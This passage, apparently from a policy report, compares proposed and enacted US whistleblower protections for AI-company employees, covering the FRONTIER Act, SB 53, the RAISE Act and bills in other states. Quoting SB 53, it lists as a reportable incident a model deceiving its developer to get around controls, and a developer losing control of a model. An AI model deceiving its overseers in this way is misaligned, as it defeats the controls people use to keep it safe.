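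The preemption clause may change. Lau and colleagues cite a November Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one, and add that Obernolte had not signed on. This change would let California keep stricter rules on audits or incidents. It would not affect protection against retaliation unless Trahan also restored a whistleblower clause, which is not among the changes Lau and colleagues list.

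### Anthropic's draft bill

One of Anthropic's earlier proposals, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, suggested making it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it follows its published safety framework. Existing whistleblower statutes would then protect an employee who reported such a lie, because it would be a clear violation of law. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, each framework would also have to describe how employees can raise concerns about its content and implementation.

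This approach needs no new employment law, but it depends on existing statutes, which often do not apply. Section 1102.5 would protect an engineer in California who exposed the lie, while an engineer elsewhere might have to show that the lie also defrauded shareholders. The approach also would not protect an employee whose company was honest about releasing a dangerous model.

In June 2026 Anthropic published a broader plan, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), written mainly for the federal government. It then turned the plan into a draft bill and shared it privately with members of Congress, and Politico reported the details in October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists protecting whistleblowers among the duties of covered developers, along with testing models, publishing safety plans and reporting major incidents to the Commerce Department. The framework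 would limit these rules to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

The law firm does not describe how the protection would work, but it says the bill borrows language from California's recent AI laws, so the whistleblower provisions may resemble those in SB 53. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, nearly the same three areas as in the FRONTIER Act. State bans on retaliation would probably remain in force under this draft too.

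Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objected that under the draft, AI companies could end up paying the salaries of the evaluators who judge their models, which would create a conflict of interest. Anthropic's reply addressed the suggestion of secrecy but not the objection about pay. The company said the bill contained the proposals it had been advocating openly since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

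The FRONTIER Act has the same problem as Anthropic's draft because developers would hire their own auditors. But it would bar a company and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it would bar fees that depend on the result. An evaluator who knows that her firm softened a report to keep a client would be a valuable whistleblower under either system. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect her from retaliation by her own firm but probably not by the developer.

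A company that drafts whistleblower rules also has a more direct conflict of interest, because it is deciding who may report on it and to whom. Anthropic has reportedly lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, so by including them in its own bill, it may have changed its position or may simply prefer a version it finds acceptable. Readers can judge which from the bill's terms, especially whether they cover contractors and what a dismissed employee could recover.

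### An employment law or a safety law

Congress could protect AI whistleblowers through a stand-alone employment law or a clause in a safety law. The proposals differ greatly in how many employers they would cover.

| Proposal | Whose workers have protection | Which developers have safety duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Those of any employer in commerce | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | Those of any employer in commerce | Frontier developers, with the main duties starting above $500 million in annual revenue |
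| FRONTIER Act | Nobody's | Frontier developers, with more duties above $50 million in revenue and from $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and the most above $5 billion and from $10 billion |
| Anthropic's proposals | Those of covered developers | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending |

An employment law could cover millions of employers, while a clause limited to frontier developers would cover what Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called a "handful of companies". Most workers who see AI cause harm work elsewhere. A safety law can also miss a dangerous developer that earns little. If the start-up described earlier, with $1 billion from investors and $5 million in sales, trained a frontier model, the FRONTIER Act would require it to publish a report before release and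 disclose critical incidents, but not to have a safety plan or an auditor. The June draft would not count it as a frontier developer because its revenue is below $50 million. The employment law would give its employees the same rights as any other employer's.

A safety law gives employees a specific violation to report. In Bullock and Arnold's example, a company misdescribes its test results. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act alone, an employee who reported this would have to argue that the danger was substantial and specific and that the company's response was inadequate. The FRONTIER Act would require the company to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk before or at the release, and would prohibit it from knowingly misstating the results. If the test was part of such an assessment, the employee could report the difference between the published figure and the real one as a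 violation, without having to prove how dangerous the model was.

Safety duties also make it harder for a company to avoid whistleblower reports by weakening its safety commitments. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to follow their published frameworks, and the Commerce Department would set minimum contents for them. A company could still weaken its framework down to that minimum, but it would have to publish a justification within 30 days of a significant change.

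A report is also more useful when its recipient can act on it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let an engineer write to a regulator but would give regulators no new power over the model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. State attorneys general who opt in could sue over other breaches and seek up to $1 million per violation per day.

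If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a breach of the FRONTIER Act's duties would automatically count as an AI violation under the whistleblower law, with no amendment to either bill. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) warns that state AI laws are outpacing federal law, leaving a gap between what is illegal and what workers may report. The FRONTIER Act would narrow that gap by creating federal equivalents for many of the state duties.

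Passing whistleblower protections separately from the FRONTIER Act has a political advantage. Saxena reports that preemption has drawn more opposition than any other part of the package, and a whistleblower clause inside the Act would fail if the dispute over state laws sank the bill. But separating them also lets Congress pass one without the other. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told the same audience as Obernolte in September that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. He did not include whistleblower protection. If Congress enacted only those measures, developers would have new duties, but their employees in many states could still lose their jobs for reporting a breach.

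## What does California's law require, and what did it leave out?

California already has a law, SB 53, that combines safety duties for AI developers with protection for their employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its first part, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most capable models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. A second part adds whistleblower protections to the state's Labor Code.

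### The expert report behind the law

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier AI models. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of academics how the state should govern these models. Bommasani and colleagues published the group's final report in June 2025.

The report's case for protecting whistleblowers starts from how little developers disclose. It cites a 2024 index in which 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks and 15% for transparency about what happens once their models are in use. The report recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state draws on developers' expertise but has ways to check their claims. Such checks include outside evaluators and employees who can speak safely.

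The report then explains that a legislature has to decide whether to cover contractors and whether to protect disclosures about risks as well as lawbreaking. The legislature also has to name who can receive these disclosures, such as a company's board or a government body, and give employees a secure and perhaps anonymous way to reach them. The report calls enforcement and non-disclosure agreements essential but sets them outside its scope. It also states that it does not argue for any particular bill.

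Bullock and Arnold (2025) commented on the draft in a personal capacity in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*. They objected to its apparent focus on breaches of company policy. They also wanted the report to discuss section 1102.5, because a new law that protected only reports of illegality would largely duplicate that section. They asked for a secure government hotline or office to receive reports about AI, with procedures for acting on them.

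The final report adopted none of these suggestions, but SB 53 partly follows them. It protects some reports of danger whether or not the company has broken a law or policy, and it leaves section 1102.5 in place. It lets employees use the state Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline rather than creating a new office.

### Which developers and which employees?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to refine it has crossed the threshold. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar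 year.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies the law covers, because it does not require developers to publish their computing totals. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI a large one. That count was probably too low, because Anthropic had told legislators that the bill would govern "frontier AI developers like Anthropic", and developers have released much more capable models since.

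Bommasani and colleagues had warned against thresholds based on company size, since a small company can build an influential and risky model. The Legislature used one anyway, but only for the heavier duties. The low-revenue start-up described earlier would be a frontier developer if it trained a large enough model, so the law would protect some of its employees.

The law protects "covered employees", whom it defines as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of incident:

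- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death, injury or property damage;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone is killed or injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

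A broad reading of "covered employee" would include everyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading would include only the members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI expects that most employees whose work relates to safety will qualify, but thinks the courts may have to decide.

The text does not mention contractors, former employees or job applicants. A contractor who works full time for one developer for years could argue that they are legally an employee. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) points to the state's broad definitions of "employee" and joint employer, and suggests that developers make sure their contractors and service providers comply too. SB 53 does not protect people whose employment falls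 under another state's or country's law, even if their employer is based in San Francisco.

### What may they report?

A covered employee may report that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this, which is close to the standard in the federal bill.

The definition of catastrophic risk makes this protection narrow. It covers only a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

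Some grave dangers fall outside this definition. A model that might kill hundreds of people in separate accidents would not qualify, because no single incident would be large enough. A cyberattack that a person directs would not qualify either, however much damage it does. Bullock and Arnold's example of a model that can attack infrastructure might be excluded both because a human has to jailbreak the model first and because the damage might be too small.

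The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form and from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in share prices does not count toward the $1 billion. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects to the exclusion for federal activity because atomic tests in Nevada were lawful and still harmed people's health.

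Under California's law, a covered employee can report a foreseeable risk before anyone is hurt. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a San Francisco Public Press investigation, claims that the law mostly protects reports made after a death or injury. But this treats the list of critical safety incidents, which determines who is a covered employee, as a list of what those employees may report.

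In the same investigation, Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy says an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know how much damage a model will do. The law requires reasonable cause rather than proof, but her underlying concern is sound because an engineer may be confident that a model is dangerous without having a good basis for estimating whether it could kill five people or 500.

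Covered employees may also report any violation of the transparency law, without showing that anyone is in danger. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If the framework promises an outside test before every release, an employee can report a skipped test even if the model seems harmless. Frontier developers of any size must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

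The Institute for Law & AI considers this wider range of reportable violations the law's main success. But the civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers, so someone at a smaller company could report a violation that carries no fine under the transparency law.

### Who may receive the report?

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin finds it unclear whether this means California's Attorney General or the federal one. It must mean California's, since the same law requires the Attorney General to send annual reports to the state Legislature. The law is less clear about whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". The federal bill avoids this doubt by naming members of Congress.

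Under SB 53's wording, an employee who reports a concern to a human resources officer may also have no protection if that officer neither supervises them nor works on safety. The law does not protect reports to journalists, even when the danger is imminent.

The law addresses the companies' concern about trade secrets by exempting employees' reports from California's public records law and requiring state officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing a report to other parts of government. Covered employees may have a stronger position than other staff in a dispute about trade secrets, because their protection lacks the trade-secret exception in section 1102.5.

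The Institute for Law & AI criticises the law for not requiring state officials to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. However, existing law requires officials to keep the identity of callers to the Attorney General's hotline confidential during the initial review, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. An employee who expects a long investigation may want confidentiality that lasts beyond that review.

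### What must the developer do?

Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights and must not retaliate against whistleblowers or use contracts that restrict reporting. Large developers must also run an internal reporting channel.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Do not retaliate against a covered employee for a protected report | Every frontier developer |
| Do not make or enforce a rule, policy or contract that prevents such a report | Every frontier developer |
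| Give covered employees clear notice of their rights | Every frontier developer |
| Provide a reasonable, anonymous internal channel | Large frontier developers |
| Update the person who made a report every month | Large frontier developers |
| Share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter | Large frontier developers |

California's rule on contracts is stricter than the federal bill's. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, while the federal bill would only make such a clause unenforceable. The word "prevent" leaves room for dispute. A company could argue that a broad promise never to criticise it, like the one in OpenAI's old exit agreements, does not stop anyone from writing to the Attorney General. A clause that only forbids talking to the press would probably be lawful under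 SB 53.

Companies can notify employees of their rights in two ways. They can post a notice in every workplace at all times and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or they can write to each covered employee at least once a year and obtain an acknowledgement. The second method requires the company to decide who is covered, and it gives anyone who receives the letter useful evidence if the company later disputes that they are covered. A cautious employer may therefore prefer the first method.

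Covered employees can use the internal channel to report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the transparency law anonymously. The company must update the employee each month on its investigation and what it has done in response, so it needs a system that can message someone whose name it does not know. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. Sending reports to the directors meets part of the Right to Warn letter's second request, which also asked for the process to reach regulators and an independent organisation.

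The law does not define what makes a reporting channel "reasonable". The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company could let its own lawyers run the channel, or an executive who might be the subject of a complaint. The company could also limit access to covered employees, which would make anonymous reporters easier to identify, and the law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify them.

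Employees may use the channel to submit a report in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects only those with reasonable cause to believe what they report. An employee who reports an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company dismissed them.

### How can an employee enforce the law?

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. SB 53 uses the same contributing-factor test as the federal bill and requires the same clear and convincing evidence for the company's defense. Unlike the federal bill, it expressly applies these burdens of proof in court.

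The law also gives employees a faster way to return to work. A covered employee can ask a California court for a temporary order as soon as they bring a case, and the judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct might deter other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order, though the company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. Because the order comes from a court, the law avoids the problem in the Exxon case, where a federal judge held that he had no power to enforce the Labor Department's preliminary order. The process also resembles what Ganz and Koch recommend, since the employee can petition the court without waiting for an agency.

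The court can make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. The law is less clear on damages. Luskin complains that the text does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, while Greenberg Traurig tells employers that covered employees may seek damages for any harm suffered. The law preserves remedies under other state laws, so an employee who reported a violation could also rely on section 1102.5. Someone who reported only a danger has a less certain claim to damages, which a court may have to settle.

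The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not raise the state's existing $10,000 maximum penalty for retaliation. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than 11 minutes, so the prospect of a lawsuit deters retaliation much more than the fine does.

Luskin also notes that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, which the federal bill would override. California probably could not have fixed this without Congress, because federal arbitration law generally prevails over state restrictions on such agreements.

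### How late amendments narrowed the law

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected more people. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described a bill that covered employees and contractors of large developers. The San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers. It traced the main change to amendments made between 2 and 5 September, which limited protection to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents.

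The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in its September analysis that the bill would no longer protect outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. It also listed other concessions made since July. The bill no longer required independent audits, and the maximum penalty for breaking the transparency rules had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. The revenue threshold for a large developer had risen from $100 million to $500 million, and the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), shows that this change was already in the 2 September text.

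Several of these changes reduced what employees could report. Legislators added the exclusions for public information and lawful federal activity, and required developers to disclose fewer incidents. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is injured, the company no longer has to tell the Office of Emergency Services, so an employee cannot report the failure to do so as a violation. Removing the audit requirement had a similar effect, because employees can no longer report a company for violating it. The committee does not list the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion among the late changes, so they were probably already in the bill.

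The public record does not show who asked for the narrower definition of a covered employee. Wiener told the Public Press that he did not recall the details, and his office said it could not answer. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no communications with Wiener or his staff. Wiener's office confirmed that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group representing AI companies, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance".

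Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a group that sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies feared more people would misuse the protections if too many were covered, and that trade secrets could leak. Gandhi said his group had tried to balance these concerns against public safety. The companies' argument supports limiting where a report may go, but it is a less persuasive reason to exclude whole groups of workers, because a contractor who writes to the Attorney General exposes no more than an employee who sends the same letter.

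Three trade associations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed special whistleblower rules for a single industry. They argued that the law should protect only reports of illegal acts, which are clearly defined, because researchers often disagree about what is dangerous. They also claimed that existing law was sufficient, citing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which they said protects reports of substantial dangers to public health or safety. That is wrong, since the act deals with fraud and securities violations.

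Some of the bill's early supporters regretted its narrower scope. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, called it "concerning". The Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none. The Senate accepted the amended bill by 29 votes to eight on 13 September, eight days after an amendment reduced the group of people protected, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

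### Would the federal bill protect employees better?

Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, argues in a post on the blog OnLabor that Congress should pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act because SB 53 covers too few people and subjects. The federal bill does not limit protection by role or type of company, and it does not require a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Gantt gives the example of an employee who discovers that a chatbot creates emotional attachments and contributes to psychotic episodes. This harm would probably not count as a catastrophic risk in California, but it could well count as a danger to public health under the federal bill.

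Luskin reaches the same conclusion and adds that the federal bill has clearer remedies. She expects companies to exploit the many qualifications in SB 53 to make lawsuits longer and more expensive. An employee deciding whether to speak may not be able to afford a lawsuit to find out how a court interprets "responsible for addressing risk".

The federal bill is stronger on whom it protects and what they may report, but California's SB 53 does more inside the company. Only SB 53 requires a developer to set up an internal reporting channel, respond to the person who used it and inform the directors. These duties can help an employee who would never consider going to court, and a company cannot withdraw them as it could a voluntary policy. Luskin herself credits the law for its internal channel and its notices to staff. The federal bill contains neither, and an employee with a strong case could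 lose by missing its 90-day deadline for complaints.

Employees outside the covered group can still use section 1102.5, and SB 53 expressly preserves their right to report violations of the new rules. The critics' complaint that the law abandons most AI workers therefore needs qualification. For example, a recruiter who learns that her employer, a large developer, has lied about complying with its safety framework can report it to the Attorney General with protection from retaliation, even though her job has nothing to do with safety. Before 2026, the same lie might not have broken any law.

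If the recruiter instead learns of a dangerous model and no rule has been broken, neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 protects her. A contractor may have no protection in either situation. The federal bill would help most in these cases. Congress could pass it without displacing SB 53, and a safety engineer in California could then use the state's channel and still have federal protection for dangers too small for SB 53 to cover.

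### The law's first year

From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to produce an annual report with anonymised totals for the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed, so official figures on how employees used the law in 2026 are not due before then. The state does not have to release the employees' reports, so the public may hear of an individual case only if the employee sues or goes to the press.

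Even the totals will be hard to interpret. A low number might mean that companies resolve problems internally, that few employees qualify, or that those who do are afraid to report. The totals will also exclude reports made only through a company's own channel, because developers do not have to tell the state how many they receive. AIWI's campaign asks companies to publish those numbers.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to the Public Press, directs the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but an order to sue does not by itself repeal a state law.

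California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Its mandate does not include the definition of a covered employee, so only the Legislature is likely to reconsider that definition. Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update the law.

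## What have other US states proposed?

Legislators in New York, Illinois and Utah have also introduced AI bills that would protect whistleblowers. New York removed the employee protections from its main AI safety bill before passing it, and Utah's bill died in the state Senate. Employees in New York and Illinois still have some protection, because both states' general whistleblower laws cover reports of danger.

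### New York's existing law

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law applies to private employers in every industry. It protects current and former employees and individual independent contractors who report something they reasonably believe violates a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This wording is close to the federal bill's. The section sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of computing power. The employee in Bullock and Arnold's example, who reports that a model can plan cyberattacks, would have a good claim in New York even if the company had broken no law.

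A worker who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order reinstatement, lost pay, legal costs and a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and can add punitive damages if the employer acted willfully or maliciously.

Under the section, AI workers must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem before they go to a public body. They can skip this step in some situations, for example when the danger is imminent and serious, or when they reasonably believe that the employer would destroy evidence or that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing.

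### How the RAISE Act lost its employee section

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, is the state's counterpart to SB 53. When Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, the bill included a section on employees. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models.

That section would have let employees warn the developer or the state attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of "critical harm", "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, involving either a weapon of mass destruction or a model that, with little human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The casualty threshold was about twice California's.

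The section would have covered more people than SB 53 does. It would have protected a developer's whole workforce, including corporate officers, whether or not they worked on safety. It would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who assessed or managed the risk of critical harm, so it might have covered some of the unpaid outside testers whom the federal bill probably leaves out. A developer would have been barred from preventing these people from reporting and required to post a notice of their rights. An employee could have asked a court for a temporary order, and the attorney general could have sought up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, payable to the employee.

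New York legislators removed all of the employee protections before they passed the bill in June 2025. In the State Senate's final print, the section that had contained those protections covers penalties instead. Legislators also removed the annual independent audit. The prints do not record a reason for either change.

The RAISE Act had therefore lost its whistleblower protections before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments with lawmakers, and the amendments did not restore them. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced the whole text with one much closer to SB 53, but left out SB 53's whistleblower provisions. None of the ten sections in the codified version, the New York State Senate's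 *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), deals with employees.

Section 740 may explain why legislators thought they could drop the protections. It already covered most of the same people, applied to much smaller dangers, and allowed recovery of lost pay, which the deleted section did not mention. Unpaid advisers lost the most, because section 740 does not cover them. Employees also lost the right to go to the attorney general without first telling a supervisor, and an express ban on contracts that prevent reports.

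The RAISE Act will still help whistleblowers when it takes effect on 1 January 2027 by giving them more violations to report. Under the New York State Senate's replacement text, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours; California usually allows 15 days. Section 740 will protect an engineer in New York who reveals that her company hid such an incident, because she will be reporting a violation of law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but individuals cannot sue under the act.

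Any member of the public can also report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office must review reports from developers, but it doesn't have to review those from the public.

### A New York bill on automated decisions

A separate New York bill, S1169, would do more to change how companies handle internal reports. The New York State Senate's *New York artificial intelligence act* (2025) aims mainly to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. It covers companies that build or use these systems and sets no minimum for revenue or computing power, so a bank with 50 employees could have the same duties as OpenAI.

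The bill's whistleblower protections, in Section 86-b, would cover employees, former employees and individual contractors who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated the act and who tell the attorney general. The employer could not retaliate or use the terms of employment to prevent the report.

Each company would have to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, as large frontier developers must in California. Employees could report a wider range of concerns than under SB 53, including a suspected violation of any law, misleading statements about how the company manages risk, and a failure to tell employees about known risks. The company would also have to tell staff who work on the systems about their rights and let its contractors' employees use the channel.

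Section 86-b bans retaliation only against people who report violations of the act to the attorney general. An engineer who lost her job after using the company's own channel would have to rely on section 740. The bill's ban on waivers is in a different section, which protects people affected by AI decisions. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) therefore overstates section 86-b when it describes the section as banning retaliation for reports of AI safety concerns and forbidding companies to make staff waive their rights.

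The New York State Senate amended the bill in May 2026 and moved the whistleblower protections to section 109. The earlier version covered any system with a material effect on a person's rights, safety or welfare. The amended version limits the whistleblower duties to companies whose systems help make decisions about matters such as employment or housing. A frontier developer would have these duties if, for example, an employer used its chatbot to rank job applicants, but not merely because its model was dangerous.

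The amendments also weakened enforcement. Under the 2025 version, the attorney general could seek up to $20,000 for each violation of the whistleblower section, and anyone harmed could sue for damages. The 2026 version removes that general right to sue and leaves section 109 off the list of sections the attorney general can enforce. An employee harmed by a violation could still ask a court for the remedies in section 740, but if a company never set up the internal channel, it is unclear who could make it do so. Leaving out section 109 may be a drafting mistake, because the list includes section 107, which only defines the bill's scope and imposes no duties.

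New York's S1169 passed the Senate on 12 June 2025 but died in the Assembly, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 1169*. The Senate sent the amended bill to the Assembly on 3 June 2026, the last action BillTrack50 listed that month. The bill will lapse at the end of 2026 unless the Assembly passes it.

### The New York attorney general's appeal

In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked workers who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through her office's secure portal. According to Mondaq's legal summary, complaints are confidential, and James cited cybersecurity, economic and wider safety risks.

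The appeal gives workers somewhere to report but no new protection from retaliation. An attorney general cannot create that protection by issuing an alert, and the authorities James cited deal with other matters. She cited the RAISE Act, New York's data security law, the federal computer-crime law and her office's general powers. Workers in New York who use the portal still depend mainly on section 740, and those who report without first telling a supervisor could lose its protection unless an exception applies.

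California's SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general and to federal authorities, but not to New York's attorney general. A safety engineer in San Francisco who used the New York portal to report a violation of law could rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which covers reports to government agencies. If she reported a catastrophic danger that broke no law, she would probably have no protection under either California law.

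James's office may also be unable to act on such a report. It can enforce the RAISE Act, but the amended act does not forbid a company to release a dangerous model. The version the Legislature passed in 2025 prohibited a release that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Section 740 could therefore protect a worker who is right about the danger even if the attorney general has no clear case to bring.

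### Illinois

Illinois's HB 3506, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act, would apply to large AI developers. According to Cortese and colleagues, it would stop them from enforcing policies or agreements that prevent employees from reporting critical AI risks internally or to regulators. It would also provide civil remedies for retaliation. A developer would have to review its non-disclosure agreements and could not use one to sue an engineer who had contacted a regulator. If the bill bans only enforcement, though, the developer could still ask new staff to sign such an agreement, a practice SB 53 forbids.

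HB 3506 was pending in August 2025. Illinois later enacted a different frontier AI bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The federal proposals treat SB 315 as a counterpart to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but they do not establish whether it protects employees. The RAISE Act copies much of SB 53 without its employee protections, so SB 315 could lack them too.

The Illinois Whistleblower Act already protects employees who report a breach of SB 315. Since 2025, it has covered employees who believe in good faith that their employer is violating a state or federal law, or is creating a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety. They may tell a supervisor or a government agency and, unlike in New York, do not have to tell the employer first. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for reinstatement and back pay, and the state attorney general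 can also bring a case.

### Utah

Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Utah's HB 286 would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill would have made a bigger difference to private-sector workers, because the state's whistleblower statute covers only public employees and workers at private companies depend mainly on the courts' public policy exception.

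State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, wrote the bill for developers above SB 53's computing threshold. Developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot that had one million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. An employee who learned that a company was ignoring its child protection plan could have had a specific breach to report. SB 53 provides no equivalent because it deals only with catastrophic risk.

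On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to Utah Senate majority leader Kirk Cullimore that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill". The bill won a unanimous vote in a House committee but died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast credits the White House with helping to stop it.

That account does not link the administration's opposition to the whistleblower clause. The administration has opposed states imposing duties like the bill's main ones, so it might have objected just as strongly to a version without the clause. Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June and will join the Senate in 2027, where he could reintroduce the bill.

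### Meeting the strictest rules in force

A developer with staff in all four states cannot meet its obligations by following only California's law. That law, SB 53, has the most detailed rules on internal reporting, but the general laws in New York and Illinois protect more people and also cover less serious dangers. The table gives the most demanding rule for each duty, excluding any employee provisions in SB 315.

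| What the developer must do | Source of the rule | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Not punish employees who report a danger, even if the company has broken no law | Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees with a good-faith belief in a substantial and specific danger |
| Extend this protection to former staff and individual contractors | New York Labor Law, section 740 | People with a reasonable belief in such a danger |
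| Not make or enforce contracts that prevent protected reports | California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Run an anonymous channel, with monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors | California's SB 53 | The same employees, at large frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | All frontier developers |

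The developer would have to post a notice of section 740 rights where its New York employees will see it, in addition to giving the notices that SB 53 requires.

SB 53 does not require a company to open its internal channel to staff in New York or Illinois, but a single channel for everyone would be simpler to run and would better protect anonymity. The company should send reports to someone with the authority to fix the problem, because New York employees must normally notify such a person before they go to the state. A New York employee who reports anonymously should keep proof of the report, since she may later have to show a court that the employer had a chance to act.

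## What does European Union law require of AI developers?

A developer with staff in the European Union has further duties, mostly under a law that applies to every industry. That law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. The AI Act of 2024, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends that protection to people who report breaches of its rules.

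### How the AI Act connects to the Directive

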